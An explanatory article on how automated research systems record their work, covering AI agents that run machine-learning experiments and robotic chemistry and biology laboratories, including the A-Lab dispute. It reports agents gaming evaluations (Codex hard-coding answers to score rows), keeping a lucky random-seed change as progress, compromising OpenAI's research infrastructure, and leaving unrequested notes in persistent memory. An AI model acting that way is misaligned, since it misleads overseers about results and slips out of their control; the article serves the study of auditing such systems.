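# Oversight Records for AI Systems That Run Machine Learning Experiments

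## What does an AI system that runs its own experiments do, and what should its records show?

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project. Machine learning, the field in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, suits these agents well because nearly all of the work happens on computers. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, edits the code, trains the model, measures it and writes up the outcome. A language model can now do each of these things. The software around the language model, called its harness, gives it tools, executes its actions and can record them. This lets the whole process from idea to written result, called the pipeline, run for hours or days with nobody watching. Oversight records are files that let someone who wasn't watching work out what happened and whether to believe the results.

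### One turn of the loop

A small public project, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), has most of the parts of an AI system that runs its own experiments. Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher, released it in March 2026. The program leaves a coding agent alone overnight to improve the training of a small language model. It has three files. `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, fetches the data and contains the scoring code. `train.py` holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` is a page of instructions in plain English and is the only file the human researcher edits.

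A version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers has an instruction file that describes the cycle. The agent thinks of a change, edits `train.py`, and commits the edit, which saves a snapshot of the code under an identifying string in Git, a widely used version-control program. It then starts a training run (one execution with fixed code, data and settings), which stops after five minutes. The agent reads the score, adds a row to a table, and either builds on the change or resets the code to the previous snapshot. If a run crashes, the agent tries to fix it and gives up after a few attempts. It then repeats the cycle. The agent is told not to stop and ask whether to continue, since the person may be asleep.

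The instruction file includes a made-up table to show the format. Slightly reworded, and without the columns for memory, speed and commit, it looks like this:

| Validation score (lower is better) | Status | What the agent tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1.859 | keep | baseline, code unchanged |
| 1.840 | keep | a higher learning rate (bigger adjustments at each training step) |
| 1.870 | discard | a different activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) |
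| 0.000 | crash | a model twice as wide, which ran out of memory |

(A crash goes in as zero. On a scale where lower is better, that would put it at the top of a careless ranking.)

The score is validation bits per byte. The model reads text that it did not train on and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next chunk of text, or token. The scorer, which is the program or person that assigns a result its score and here is a function in `prepare.py`, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes

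bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the whole validation text and B is its length in bytes. A model that predicts well needs fewer bits. Dividing by bytes and not by tokens keeps the comparison fair between models that cut text into longer or shorter pieces.

At five minutes a run, the agent completes about 12 runs an hour and 100 a night. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent finished 126 runs in one night and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a longer session of 700 experiments over two days, in which the agent found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

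Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML, the older automated search over model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that AutoML had nothing like a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. Whether or not the approach is new, this difference matters for records. An AutoML system typically picks from options its designers wrote, so a list of its picks describes most of the experiment. An agent that can rewrite anything isn't limited to preset options, so the record has to include the code itself.

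### What a better score leaves open

The training program sets the model's starting values at random, using a number called the seed, so identical code scores slightly differently with a different seed. A commenter in a Hacker News thread that simonpure posted noticed that the last "kept improvement" on the project's progress plot was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed the seed, got a better score by chance, and kept the change.

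An anonymous forum comment is a weak source, but the effect it describes is real and can occur without a bug or bad intent. Suppose that 100 runs differ only by chance and their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best score will on average be about 2.5σ better than the mean, and an agent that keeps whatever beats the current best will record the difference as progress. The 11% on a larger model is therefore better evidence than the overnight curve, because a lucky seed's advantage should not carry over. Hardware also adds noise. In the Apple version, training speed varies by 3–5% between identical runs, depending on scheduling and heat, and a faster run fits in more training under a fixed time limit. The agent is instructed to repeat marginal cases before it decides.

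The other trouble is that an agent which consults the same validation score hundreds of times may end up fitting its changes to that particular data. The usual remedy is a held-out test: data or tasks that the agent does not get to see until its result is final. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, wrote the goal down formally. If A is the set of candidate programs that the agent produced during its search, the one to return is

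M* = argmax S_test(M′), over all M′ in A

on condition that the agent made its choices along the way without using S_test, the held-out score, to explore. It may use the development score, S_dev, as freely as it likes. In their own system, Arbor, a candidate becomes the new best version only if it also improves on held-out data. Even that leaks a little, since each promotion reveals whether one more candidate passed, so a careful record would include how many times the system consulted the test.

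*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop like Karpathy's on a real product, a checker for people memorising the Quran. The task was to identify which verses appear in a noisy speech transcript and split the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had three runs each. Codex reached a mean error score of 0.0071 and Claude Code 0.0783. But Codex got its lower score largely by writing the answers to individual evaluation rows into its program. It hard-coded 19 to 41 verse numbers per run, while Claude Code hard-coded none.

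In a second study the researchers added a held-out test, told both agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers when they failed, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising disappeared, and so did Codex's tenfold lead. The researchers made four changes at once, so this result can't be attributed to the held-out test alone. Codex's programs were still better at finding and splitting verses in the held-out recordings, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, so Codex had also found a decent method. No one could have learned any of this from the first set of scores. The researchers found the memorised answers by counting six-digit numbers in the final code, which they could do because they had kept the code of every run.

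### Bigger loops

Autoresearch has one file and one number, but other agents have much more room. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for research on post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. It reproduces a single turn by an agent twelve hours into its work. The agent had earlier set a small program to watch the training log and wake it at a given event. When it woke, it compared the model's validation answers before training with those after 25 steps, and saw that answers made by always taking the likeliest next word were still getting cut off. It read the code that generates practice answers and wrote a replacement that uses the likeliest-word method for a quarter of them. In the same turn, it dropped the larger logic puzzles from its training problems, leaving 6,398, split the mathematics problems by source, and resumed training. A one-line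 description of this turn would leave out the diagnosis, and the next score would combine the effects of the new code and the new problems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how much agents work inside the company. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, agents' total working time was still below people's. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

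These are measures of activity, and an hour of agent running time does not equal an hour of a researcher's output. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity has also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents. It also counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The company reports that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

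Still, 3.1 workdays is nearly 25 hours of agent activity for every eight hours a person works. Nobody can judge results on that scale by watching the work, so the people who decide what to pursue rely on records.

### Who reads the records

A log is the machine-written record of what happened, in order. A report is the agent's own written account, such as a summary, status note or paper. The two are easy to confuse. The results table in autoresearch is a short report, though it looks like a log, because the agent fills it in. The log is the output that the training script writes to disk. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which covers four attempts at autonomous research, lists "Log Everything" among its lessons, both to keep long projects going and to allow later review. But some of that logging came from a prompt that asked the agent to write up its work and decisions after each session,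 and those write-ups are reports.

Provenance is the record of which data, code, settings and actors produced a result. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, reduces it to two questions about any file: where did it come from, and could someone obtain it again?

The supervising researcher is usually the first to read the records, often the next morning, and mostly wants to know what to try next. Failed experiments are as useful for this as successful ones. Arbor, a system built by Jin and colleagues, stores its work as a tree that records each hypothesis with the code version that tested it, the score and the lesson drawn, even for abandoned directions. The supervisor also needs to keep understanding the project over the longer term. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews existing proposals for measuring automated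 research and objects that none of them makes development conditional on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

A reviewer who wasn't involved in the research has to question a finished report. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, checked what the makers of 24 automated research systems had released. The makers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For many of the systems, a reviewer can therefore read the code but can't tell which run produced the number in the paper. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that reviewers work from a graph of the research's artifacts instead of from the paper alone.

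Safety teams look for actions that may never affect a score and that a results table does not record. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Askarbekuly and colleagues saw milder behavior on one laptop. An agent read the work of a parallel run through shared Git data, and agents left notes for "future runs", without being asked, in a memory that outlasted the session.

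The outside assessor, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, has the least access. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy group at Georgetown University, concluded that nearly all the available evidence on automated AI research is what companies choose to release, and that those releases are patchy. OpenAI's figures, for example, are welcome, but the company chose the measures and did the counting. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes standard metrics for how far automation has gone and how oversight is changing. These would help track trends, but someone would still have to examine the underlying records to determine whether a particular result is sound.

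Each of these readers needs answers to one or more of five questions. Autoresearch is a fair first test because it is simple and nobody designed it for auditors.

1. What did the agent do? For changes that it kept, the answer is good. Each one is a commit that anybody can read and run again.
2. What supports each claim? Every row of the table has a commit's identifier next to the score, so a reader can get from the number to the code, provided that the agent copied both correctly.
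3. What did the agent discard? Here the record is thin. Resetting the code takes a failed attempt off the branch, and the instructions keep the table itself out of version control. Lose the table and the night looks like an unbroken string of successes.
4. Who decided? The agent made each choice to keep or discard, under rules that a person wrote. If that person steps in at run 60, the table has no place to put it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) makes the case for interaction logs on these grounds, since they can preserve who contributed which decision, where a bare statement that the team used AI cannot.
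5. Does the result recur? One run per change cannot settle that.

### Why laboratories come into it

Chemists, materials scientists and biologists ran into these questions earlier. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) uses the term "self-driving laboratory" for a system that couples planning to automated execution and measurement in a closed loop. Software picks the next experiment, robots or instruments carry it out, and the measurement informs the next pick. Karpathy's loop works the same way, except that it experiments on `train.py` instead of laboratory samples.

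Ding and colleagues trace today's research agents back to the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, among them Adam, which they describe as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Those systems logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form so that people could audit each claim. Records can also build on general standards such as the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV-O, a vocabulary for stating which activity produced a thing, what that activity used and who was responsible.

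The comparison with chemistry is limited. AI research should be easier to check in one respect, because repeating a five-minute training run takes code, data, a seed and a suitable machine, while repeating a chemical synthesis takes materials and bench time. But a chemist's claim has to be tested against a physical sample, whereas the measuring instrument in machine learning is itself a program, often on the same disk as the experiment. In autoresearch, the safeguard against the agent editing that program is a line in the instructions.

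## How do automated chemistry and biology laboratories record their experiments?

An automated laboratory has to record both what the software ordered and what happened to the sample, and keep the two records aligned. The builders of the robot scientists Adam and Eve wrote out whole investigations in formal logic. Groups that run self-driving laboratories have worked more on the differences between what the software commands and what physically happens. Drug-safety laboratories must follow laws on how a person may correct a recorded number.

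### One gene in Adam's record

Adam was a robotic system at Aberystwyth University in Wales that studied yeast. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes its freezer, liquid handlers, incubators and plate readers, and the three robot arms that carried samples between them. Adam could set up up to 1,000 experiments a day. It looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists know are in yeast but have not matched to a gene. Its software proposed 20 gene–enzyme pairs covering 13 enzymes, and the experiments supported 12 pairs that were new to science.

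To record all this, the team built LABORS, an ontology, or formal vocabulary that defines what kinds of things exist in a subject and how they may relate. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes how LABORS divides research into nested units such as studies, trials, tests and replicates. LABORS also requires the record to include the design, the layout of each plate, the expected and actual results, and the temperature, humidity and time. The team stored the entries in a database and translated them into Datalog, a logic language that a program can search and reason over.

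The 2009 paper that announced Adam's discoveries put the record at over 10,000 research units, nested 10 levels deep and tied to 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* gives the size as 366 megabytes. (King and colleagues later counted 9,312 units, perhaps because they drew the boundary of the investigation differently.)

The gene YER152C shows how the record works. Adam's model of yeast chemistry included an enzyme, number 2.6.1.39 in the standard catalogue, that helps the cell make lysine. The software found a rat gene for this enzyme and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. It found three and turned each into a hypothesis. YER152C was the closest match.

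A robot can't watch a gene encode an enzyme, but it can grow yeast. So the software derived predictions about growth: if the hypothesis is right, adding certain nutrients should affect yeast that lacks YER152C differently from ordinary yeast. Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011), in *Representation of research hypotheses*, reproduce the entries:

| Stage | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | `encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)` |
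| Its negation | `not_encodes(yer152c, ec.2.6.1.39)` |
| Predictions | `affects_growth(c00047, delta YER152C)`, and the same for nutrients c00449 and c00956 |
| Results (two of them) | `affects_growth(c00047, delta YER152C)` and `not_affects_growth(c00449, delta YER152C)` |
| Conclusion | hypothesis confirmed |

The team included the second row, which looks redundant, because a database treats whatever it doesn't contain as false, while an ontology treats it as unknown. Writing out the negation avoids having to choose between these interpretations.

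Each prediction compares two differences. If *g* is growth, the deletion strain is the yeast without the gene, and the wild type is ordinary yeast, then the prediction is that

*g*(deletion, with nutrient) − *g*(deletion, without) ≠ *g*(wild type, with nutrient) − *g*(wild type, without)

That makes four combinations of strain and medium. A standard plate has 96 wells, so each combination got 24. The software arranged them in six Latin squares, grids in which every combination appears once in each row and column. This kept conditions in one part of the plate from favoring any combination. Adam measured how cloudy each well became, fitted a growth curve to the readings, and used decision trees and random forests (a method that pools many decision trees) to judge whether the two differences really differed from each other.

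A reader can follow the tree down from the investigation into automating science, which contains an investigation into whether Adam can discover anything new. Below that, in order, are the study of orphan enzymes, the study of enzyme 2.6.1.39, the cycle of studies of YER152C, the study itself, the first cycle of that study, the trial of lysine, the test of adding lysine, and replicate 1. The replicate holds 298 growth readings and 51 readings from before the main growth phase. A reader can trace each reading back up the tree to the hypothesis it bears on.

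The codes were more reliable than the English translation. Soldatova and Rzhetsky translate c00449 as lysine, so in their English version of the result, lysine made no difference. In the *Supporting Online Material*, however, lysine is c00047, the nutrient that did make a difference. Anyone who read only the English sentence would conclude the opposite about lysine, and could discover the mistake only by checking the codes.

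### A complete record of a wrong conclusion

Adam's conclusions were either confirmed or denied, which was too crude for YER152C. The estimated probability of getting so clear a difference by chance was 0.033, the highest among the 18 pairs with probabilities under 0.05. The team ran enzyme tests by hand and bred yeast that lacked two of the candidate genes. Their *Summary of Evidence About the Genes Encoding the Orphan Enzyme 2A2OA* lists the points for and against each gene, and rates the evidence for YER152C as generally the weakest of the three. They wrote that YER152C "probably" encodes the enzyme. Soldatova and Rzhetsky wanted future records to hold probabilities, along with the source and uncertainty of each.

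The gene YIL033C is a more worrying case because the evidence looked excellent. Adam's software predicted that the gene encodes an enzyme called glutaminase. All 11 nutrients that should have affected the deletion strain did so, and the probability of this happening by chance was below 0.0001. But earlier experiments by other biologists had shown that YIL033C helps to control enzymes, and that role may be enough to explain the growth results. Adam's model of yeast did not include control mechanisms, so its software could not have taken this explanation into account. The record of the experiment was complete, but people found the likely error by reading the literature. The formal record then helped them see which assumption had produced it.

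Ding and colleagues call the robot scientists' claims "auditable by construction". That seems fair for the reasoning, but it's less true of the hardware. King and colleagues chose not to record the robots' movements because they thought a record should hold the essentials in a form that software can process. The program that drove Adam's equipment was closed-source software from Caliper Life Sciences. Sparkes and colleagues admit that people detect some faults more easily than the robot does, such as flawed plastic ware, a broken instrument or a plate in the wrong place.

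King and colleagues queried the formal record for runs with matching strains and media, which they couldn't have done with a written paper, and used those runs to study a new question without doing new experiments. They found that removing a non-essential enzyme generally made yeast grow better. The team also put the record online, with a file for each of the 20 genes. The catalogue, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, has a dated notice saying that the team changed the relation linking research units to one another in May 2010. Including this notice is good practice because a later reader could otherwise mistake a change in the format for a change in the findings.

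Getting others to use the same vocabulary was harder. The Ontology for Biomedical Investigations (OBI) is a shared vocabulary for the field, and Adam's team joined the group behind it in 2008. Soldatova and Rzhetsky objected that OBI gave investigations no inputs, so a hypothesis from one study couldn't formally feed into the next. OBI also rested on a philosophical framework that admits only classes with real instances, which an unconfirmed hypothesis might lack. The workaround was to treat a hypothesis as a piece of text, because the text exists even if what it describes does not. *Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI* represents one of Adam's investigations this way, with each prediction as a "hypothesis textual entity".

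Adam's successor, Eve, screened chemicals for possible drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, report that every plate had a bar code and that the system recorded its movements. This closes part of the gap Adam left. They released the known-drug screening results in RDF, a standard web format for linked facts.

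Later, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used Eve to check 74 published statements about how drugs change gene activity in breast cancer cells. Two teams worked months apart in the same laboratory. They found a repeatable change for 43 statements, and for 22 the change agreed with the published claim. They used their own standard protocols rather than the original procedures, because many published protocols leave out too much for even a human scientist to repeat them reliably.

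Reder, Gower and colleagues (2023) write in *Genesis-DB* that the group's earlier robots, Adam and Eve, both lacked adequate databases. Both had to rely on internal copies of outside databases, because an unannounced change to the original could crash the software. The team froze Adam's main biological database as of October 2006. Genesis-DB, built for the group's next robot, requires an ontology for everything it stores. By convention, ontology maintainers mark outdated terms as obsolete instead of deleting them, so old records stay readable.

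### When the command and the event disagree

In Adam's case the record was strongest on reasoning. Self-driving laboratories have pushed further on the physical side, where a device can acknowledge a command and then not carry it out. A message arrives late, the hardware times out, or a part slips. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore asks for evidence that each step physically finished, in addition to the software's acknowledgement. It would have the record of every operation join:

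- a permanent identifier for the sample, and the samples it came from
- an identifier for the operation, with the versions of the protocol and the device
- the state of calibration and the conditions actually reached
- the raw data and the version of the analysis

A reader can test such a record by following one sample through every operation. At each step, the reader should be able to tell whether the device only acknowledged the command, something verified the physical result, or the outcome is still unresolved.

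The record should include the conditions an experiment actually reached as a separate entry, because they often differ from the settings. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of the methods that choose the next experiment, gives the example of growing a material on a heated surface. The log usually holds the heater's setting or a reading from a nearby sensor, but the surface itself can be at a substantially different temperature. This gap changes as calibration drifts, sources run down and residue from earlier runs builds up in the chamber, so two runs with identical settings, months apart, may take place under different conditions. The review recommends recording the setting, any available reading and the calibration state, and periodically repeating a reference experiment to check that early and late results remain comparable.

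It also warns against confusing a failed measurement with a bad material. If a sensor fails and the software enters a poor score, the program that picks the next experiment will avoid a material that nobody has tested. Autoresearch's table similarly records a crash as 0.000, and only the status column keeps that entry from being mistaken for a measured result.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* describes a more detailed scheme for recording errors. Its record consists of events: an observation, a proposal from the model, a decision by the safety check, a command sent to a device, the device's reply, or a step taken to recover. Each event links to the event that caused it. If a reaction never got hot, the chain of events would show whether the model proposed the wrong temperature, the safety check blocked the proposal, or the heater failed. Each problem would need a different repair,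 but a log that recorded only "failed" would not distinguish between them.

In that design, devices keep their own clocks, so the order in which messages arrive can't establish what caused what, and the system has to record how far each clock is off. Commands carry a key that lets the software recognize a repeat, so that a retry after a lost reply doesn't dispense the same liquid twice. Most of this is still a plan. The team has an initial version of the control software but has not yet run tests on hardware.

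The title of *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) refers to the principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The paper proposes an "Instrument Trace", a long-term record of how people actually used an instrument, to be kept alongside a trace of the sample and a trace of the decisions. The researchers tried to recover such a trace from years of atomic force microscope files, including the state of the probe and the small adjustments that operators made while tuning the microscope. They had to reconstruct these details because the laboratory hadn't recorded them properly at the time.

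### Shared standards, and a notebook that lost its numbers

Several standards cover parts of running and recording automated experiments. SiLA 2 defines a common way for instruments to list their functions and accept commands, so one program can run equipment from different manufacturers. PROV-O provides a vocabulary for describing provenance, and RO-Crate packages research files with a structured description of them.

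Use of these standards looks patchy. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) name poor interoperability as one thing that held back the first generation of self-driving laboratories. Even *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, which is about traceability, lists its SiLA 2 connections and PROV-O export as future work. King and colleagues had blamed the limits of earlier reporting standards on human nature, because a standard can only require what a working scientist can reasonably be expected to write down.

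Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited the notebook of a materials laboratory in which seven people and several AI agents made 7,710 entries over seven months. They compared all 26 numbers stored for six studies that people had recorded by hand with the values the notebook's own software read from the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no value to compare with. One person had entered a coating thickness as 319.4 meters. In another study, the stored hardness was 14.1 gigapascals, while the file gave 8.97.

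The audit shows that nobody could settle the hardness discrepancy from the notebook alone. Someone might have changed the file, a new version of the software might have computed the value differently, or the person might have picked a different dent in the sample. The link from sample to file had mostly survived because the notebook's structure enforced it, but the link from file to number depended on people and was lost. Twenty-six numbers from one laboratory can't establish a general error rate, and a number without a match isn't necessarily wrong. For film thicknesses, the software didn't extract the quantity that people had entered.

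The agents did the opposite in two studies that they recorded. They named the source file for every reported number, and the values that Penkov and Shen spot-checked were correct. But the agents wrote all the numbers in free text and left the results table empty, even in a study with 397 attached files. A person could follow the text easily, but a program searching the table would have found no results.

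Penkov and Shen then rebuilt the notebook so that every stored value carries its source file, the version of the software that read it, and any choice a person made during the analysis. The notebook can now reread the files and flag numbers that no longer match. In two further studies that agents recorded, every value passed, though the designers were testing their own system. The check can confirm that a number came from a file, but not that the file belongs to the right sample. In one of the earlier studies, a file attached to one specimen had another specimen's code in its title.

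### Laboratories that must keep the old number

The notebook's log records who wrote each entry and when, but if someone replaces a value, the old one disappears. Penkov and Shen point out that regulated pharmaceutical laboratories must preserve the old value.

In the United States, two sets of rules matter most for laboratory records. Good laboratory practice (GLP), in Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers safety studies that companies run before testing a product on people. Part 11 of the same title, from 1997, covers electronic records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require. Inspectors and trainers use the acronym ALCOA (attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate) to sum up what they expect of data.

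| | A new entry | A correction |
|---|---|---|
| GLP | The person records it promptly, dates it and signs or initials it. An automated system must identify whoever is responsible for the input. | The original stays readable. The change carries a reason, a date and a name. |
| Part 11 | The system itself stamps the date and time of each entry, in an audit trail that it generates securely. | The system logs the change or deletion without hiding the earlier value. The laboratory keeps the trail as long as the record. |
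| ALCOA | A reader can tell who recorded it, and that they did so at the time of the work. | The first record survives, and a reader can tell who changed it and when. |

Under GLP, the hardness value of 14.1 would stay visible beside its replacement, with a name, a date and a reason such as "misread file". Part 11's audit-trail clause doesn't require a reason, so a laboratory that met only that clause could show that someone changed the number but not why. GLP also requires a quality assurance unit, separate from the people who run the study, to check that the final report accurately reflects the raw data.

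Rules that assume a person is responsible for every entry are hard to apply to AI agents. In Penkov and Shen's laboratory, agents made some entries under the first author's account and the rest under one agent account that two programs shared. The notebook marked entries that came through the agents' interface, but the account name alone would not satisfy the "attributable" requirement in ALCOA.

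In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail clause, but the underlying rules, such as GLP, stayed in force. FDA inspectors have used separate manufacturing rules to cite drug-factory laboratories where analysts shared a login, could delete test files, or had switched off the audit trail. Without an audit trail, an inspector can't rule out "testing into compliance", the agency's term for repeating a test until it passes and reporting only the pass. An AI agent that tries random seeds until one beats the previous best result is doing something very similar.

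In 2005 the FDA inspected Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, and found that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones by pasting in parts of other charts, changing sample weights and swapping vials. The company recalled its products and went bankrupt. It did have an audit trail, and the inspectors faulted its quality unit for not reviewing it. A careful review might still have missed some of the fraud, because an audit trail can show that someone edited a weight but not that they swapped a vial.

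### What people fix by hand

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of this physical work remains. The team, based at Argonne National Laboratory, built a self-driving laboratory to test how long battery chemicals last in different solvents. The chemicals react with air, so the tests depend on good seals. In an early version, the team sealed plates with a thin film and put them in a reader outside the protective chamber. Air leaked through the film and bleached the samples from the top down.

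Every field in a log of that run could have been correct despite the leak, because the plate reader measured the right wells at the right times and the color did fade. The team recognized the leak because their control samples also faded, in visible layers. Later, condensation came and went unpredictably on the seals, bending the light and shifting the readings. In another run, a robot was slightly misaligned with the narrow wells and picked up the whole plate when it went to fetch more liquid.

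People handle such problems and also do much of the routine work. The study involved about 150 chemicals, which staff had to find, buy and prepare by hand on what Robertson and colleagues call a "punishing" weekly schedule. They warn that faster machines can create more low-skill manual work and wear operators out. Records are most likely to fail at these manual steps. Someone who straightens a plate or presses down a loose seal has changed the experiment, but no instrument logs the change. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* would require a laboratory to report any manual step that its guarantees depend on, but tired operators would still have to write those steps down.

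## What did the dispute over the A-Lab show?

The dispute over the A-Lab showed that an automated laboratory can draw the wrong conclusion from its records even when they are good enough for outsiders to find its mistakes. The A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it attempted 58 compounds in 17 days and made 41 new ones. Within months, other chemists reviewed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026, and the paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

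### From a database entry to a powder

The A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their computed properties. The software took entries marked "theoretical", which had no counterpart in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. It kept those predicted to be stable or very nearly stable. To screen for novelty, it dropped any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to be stable in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

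For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model chose the temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the slurry and heated it in a furnace for four hours. They then ground up the product and X-rayed it. If no recipe produced a powder that was more than half target, the software identified which reactions had interfered and proposed new recipes. The laboratory tried 355 recipes in total.

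The X-ray machine identifies crystals by the angles at which they scatter X-rays strongly. These follow Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between repeating layers of atoms, n is a whole number, and the scattered beam leaves at an angle of 2θ to the original one. A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a pattern of many peaks, which works as a fingerprint. A mixture produces several fingerprints on top of one another.

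A neural network proposed which crystals a powder contained. Another program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of those crystals until the calculated pattern comes as close as possible to the measured one. The program tried to minimize

R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w(y_measured)² ]

where y is the intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report training this program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and testing it on three mixtures of two others. That is very little practice for a program that had to judge dozens of unfamiliar compounds, many with more complicated structures. When the automated fit was poor, a person took over.

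### Ordered and disordered crystals

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes. For 24 of them, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and the critics found no evidence that the A-Lab had made the ordered version.

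In a crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, the two metals are similar enough to occupy the same positions. If the crystal is ordered, each position always holds the same metal, like a tiled floor in which every fourth tile is black. In a disordered crystal, the metals are arranged at random across the same positions, in the same proportions.

An ordered arrangement often repeats over a longer distance, because one has to move further along before the pattern starts again. By Bragg's law, a larger d means a smaller θ, so order tends to add peaks at low angles. The A-Lab paper claimed an ordered crystal, Mg₃NiO₄, that should have a peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern has no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit tells the rest of the story. It was 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), against 4.214 for magnesium oxide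 and 4.172 for nickel oxide. If size changes in proportion to composition, nickel's share of the metal is

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter, as intended. The powder therefore had the right atoms in the right amounts, but as a disordered blend that chemists have studied for many years.

Mg₃NiO₄ is an easy case because order would have visibly changed its X-ray pattern. Order between tin and antimony is harder to detect, because X-rays scatter off electrons and the two atoms have almost the same number, 50 and 51. The predicted pattern for the A-Lab's Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ is almost identical to that of Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅, a disordered compound from the 1980s with the same elements in the same proportions. For another target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would have produced a distinctive peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

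### How the difference got through

The problem began with the Materials Project database, which lists every compound as ordered because its calculations can't represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium. A disordered crystal that chemists already know can therefore appear in it as an ordered, "theoretical" one with no match in the ICSD. The novelty screen was supposed to catch known compounds but missed many of these.

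The refinement program then applied too weak a test. A small missing peak barely changes R_wp, the measure of fit, even when the claim depends on that peak. The program also searched for a model that fitted the pattern, but a good fit to the target doesn't rule out an equally good fit to a known material. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the pattern with known ones. They refitted the Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ pattern with the known disordered compound and some leftover tin oxide, which together explained it.

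Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist who wasn't involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the AI hadn't recognized that atoms can mix on the same site. She is probably right about the software, but the team also contributed to the error. According to the methods section of the 2023 paper, when a fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they tried again with a disordered version of the target. So they knew that disorder was common, but they treated it as a detail of the target when it was often a sign that they had made a material already in the catalogue.

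The critics also raised problems other than disorder. They judged 18 of the 36 fits too poor to prove anything, often because the model missed strong peaks. In eight cases the published structure file differed from the predicted structure, and three compounds were already known. Many compounds had more than one of these problems. The critics accepted three of the A-Lab paper's identifications as correct, all of compounds that other researchers had reported between 2021 and 2023.

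### 43, 41, 40 and 36

Published accounts of the A-Lab give several different totals, and the number 36 refers to two different sets of compounds.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 | Compounds that the 2023 paper said the A-Lab had made by itself, from 58 targets |
| 43 | The 41, plus two that people made afterwards, one by using a higher temperature and one by regrinding and reheating the powder |
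| 36, in the critique | The 43, minus seven "partial successes" in which the target was less than half of the powder |
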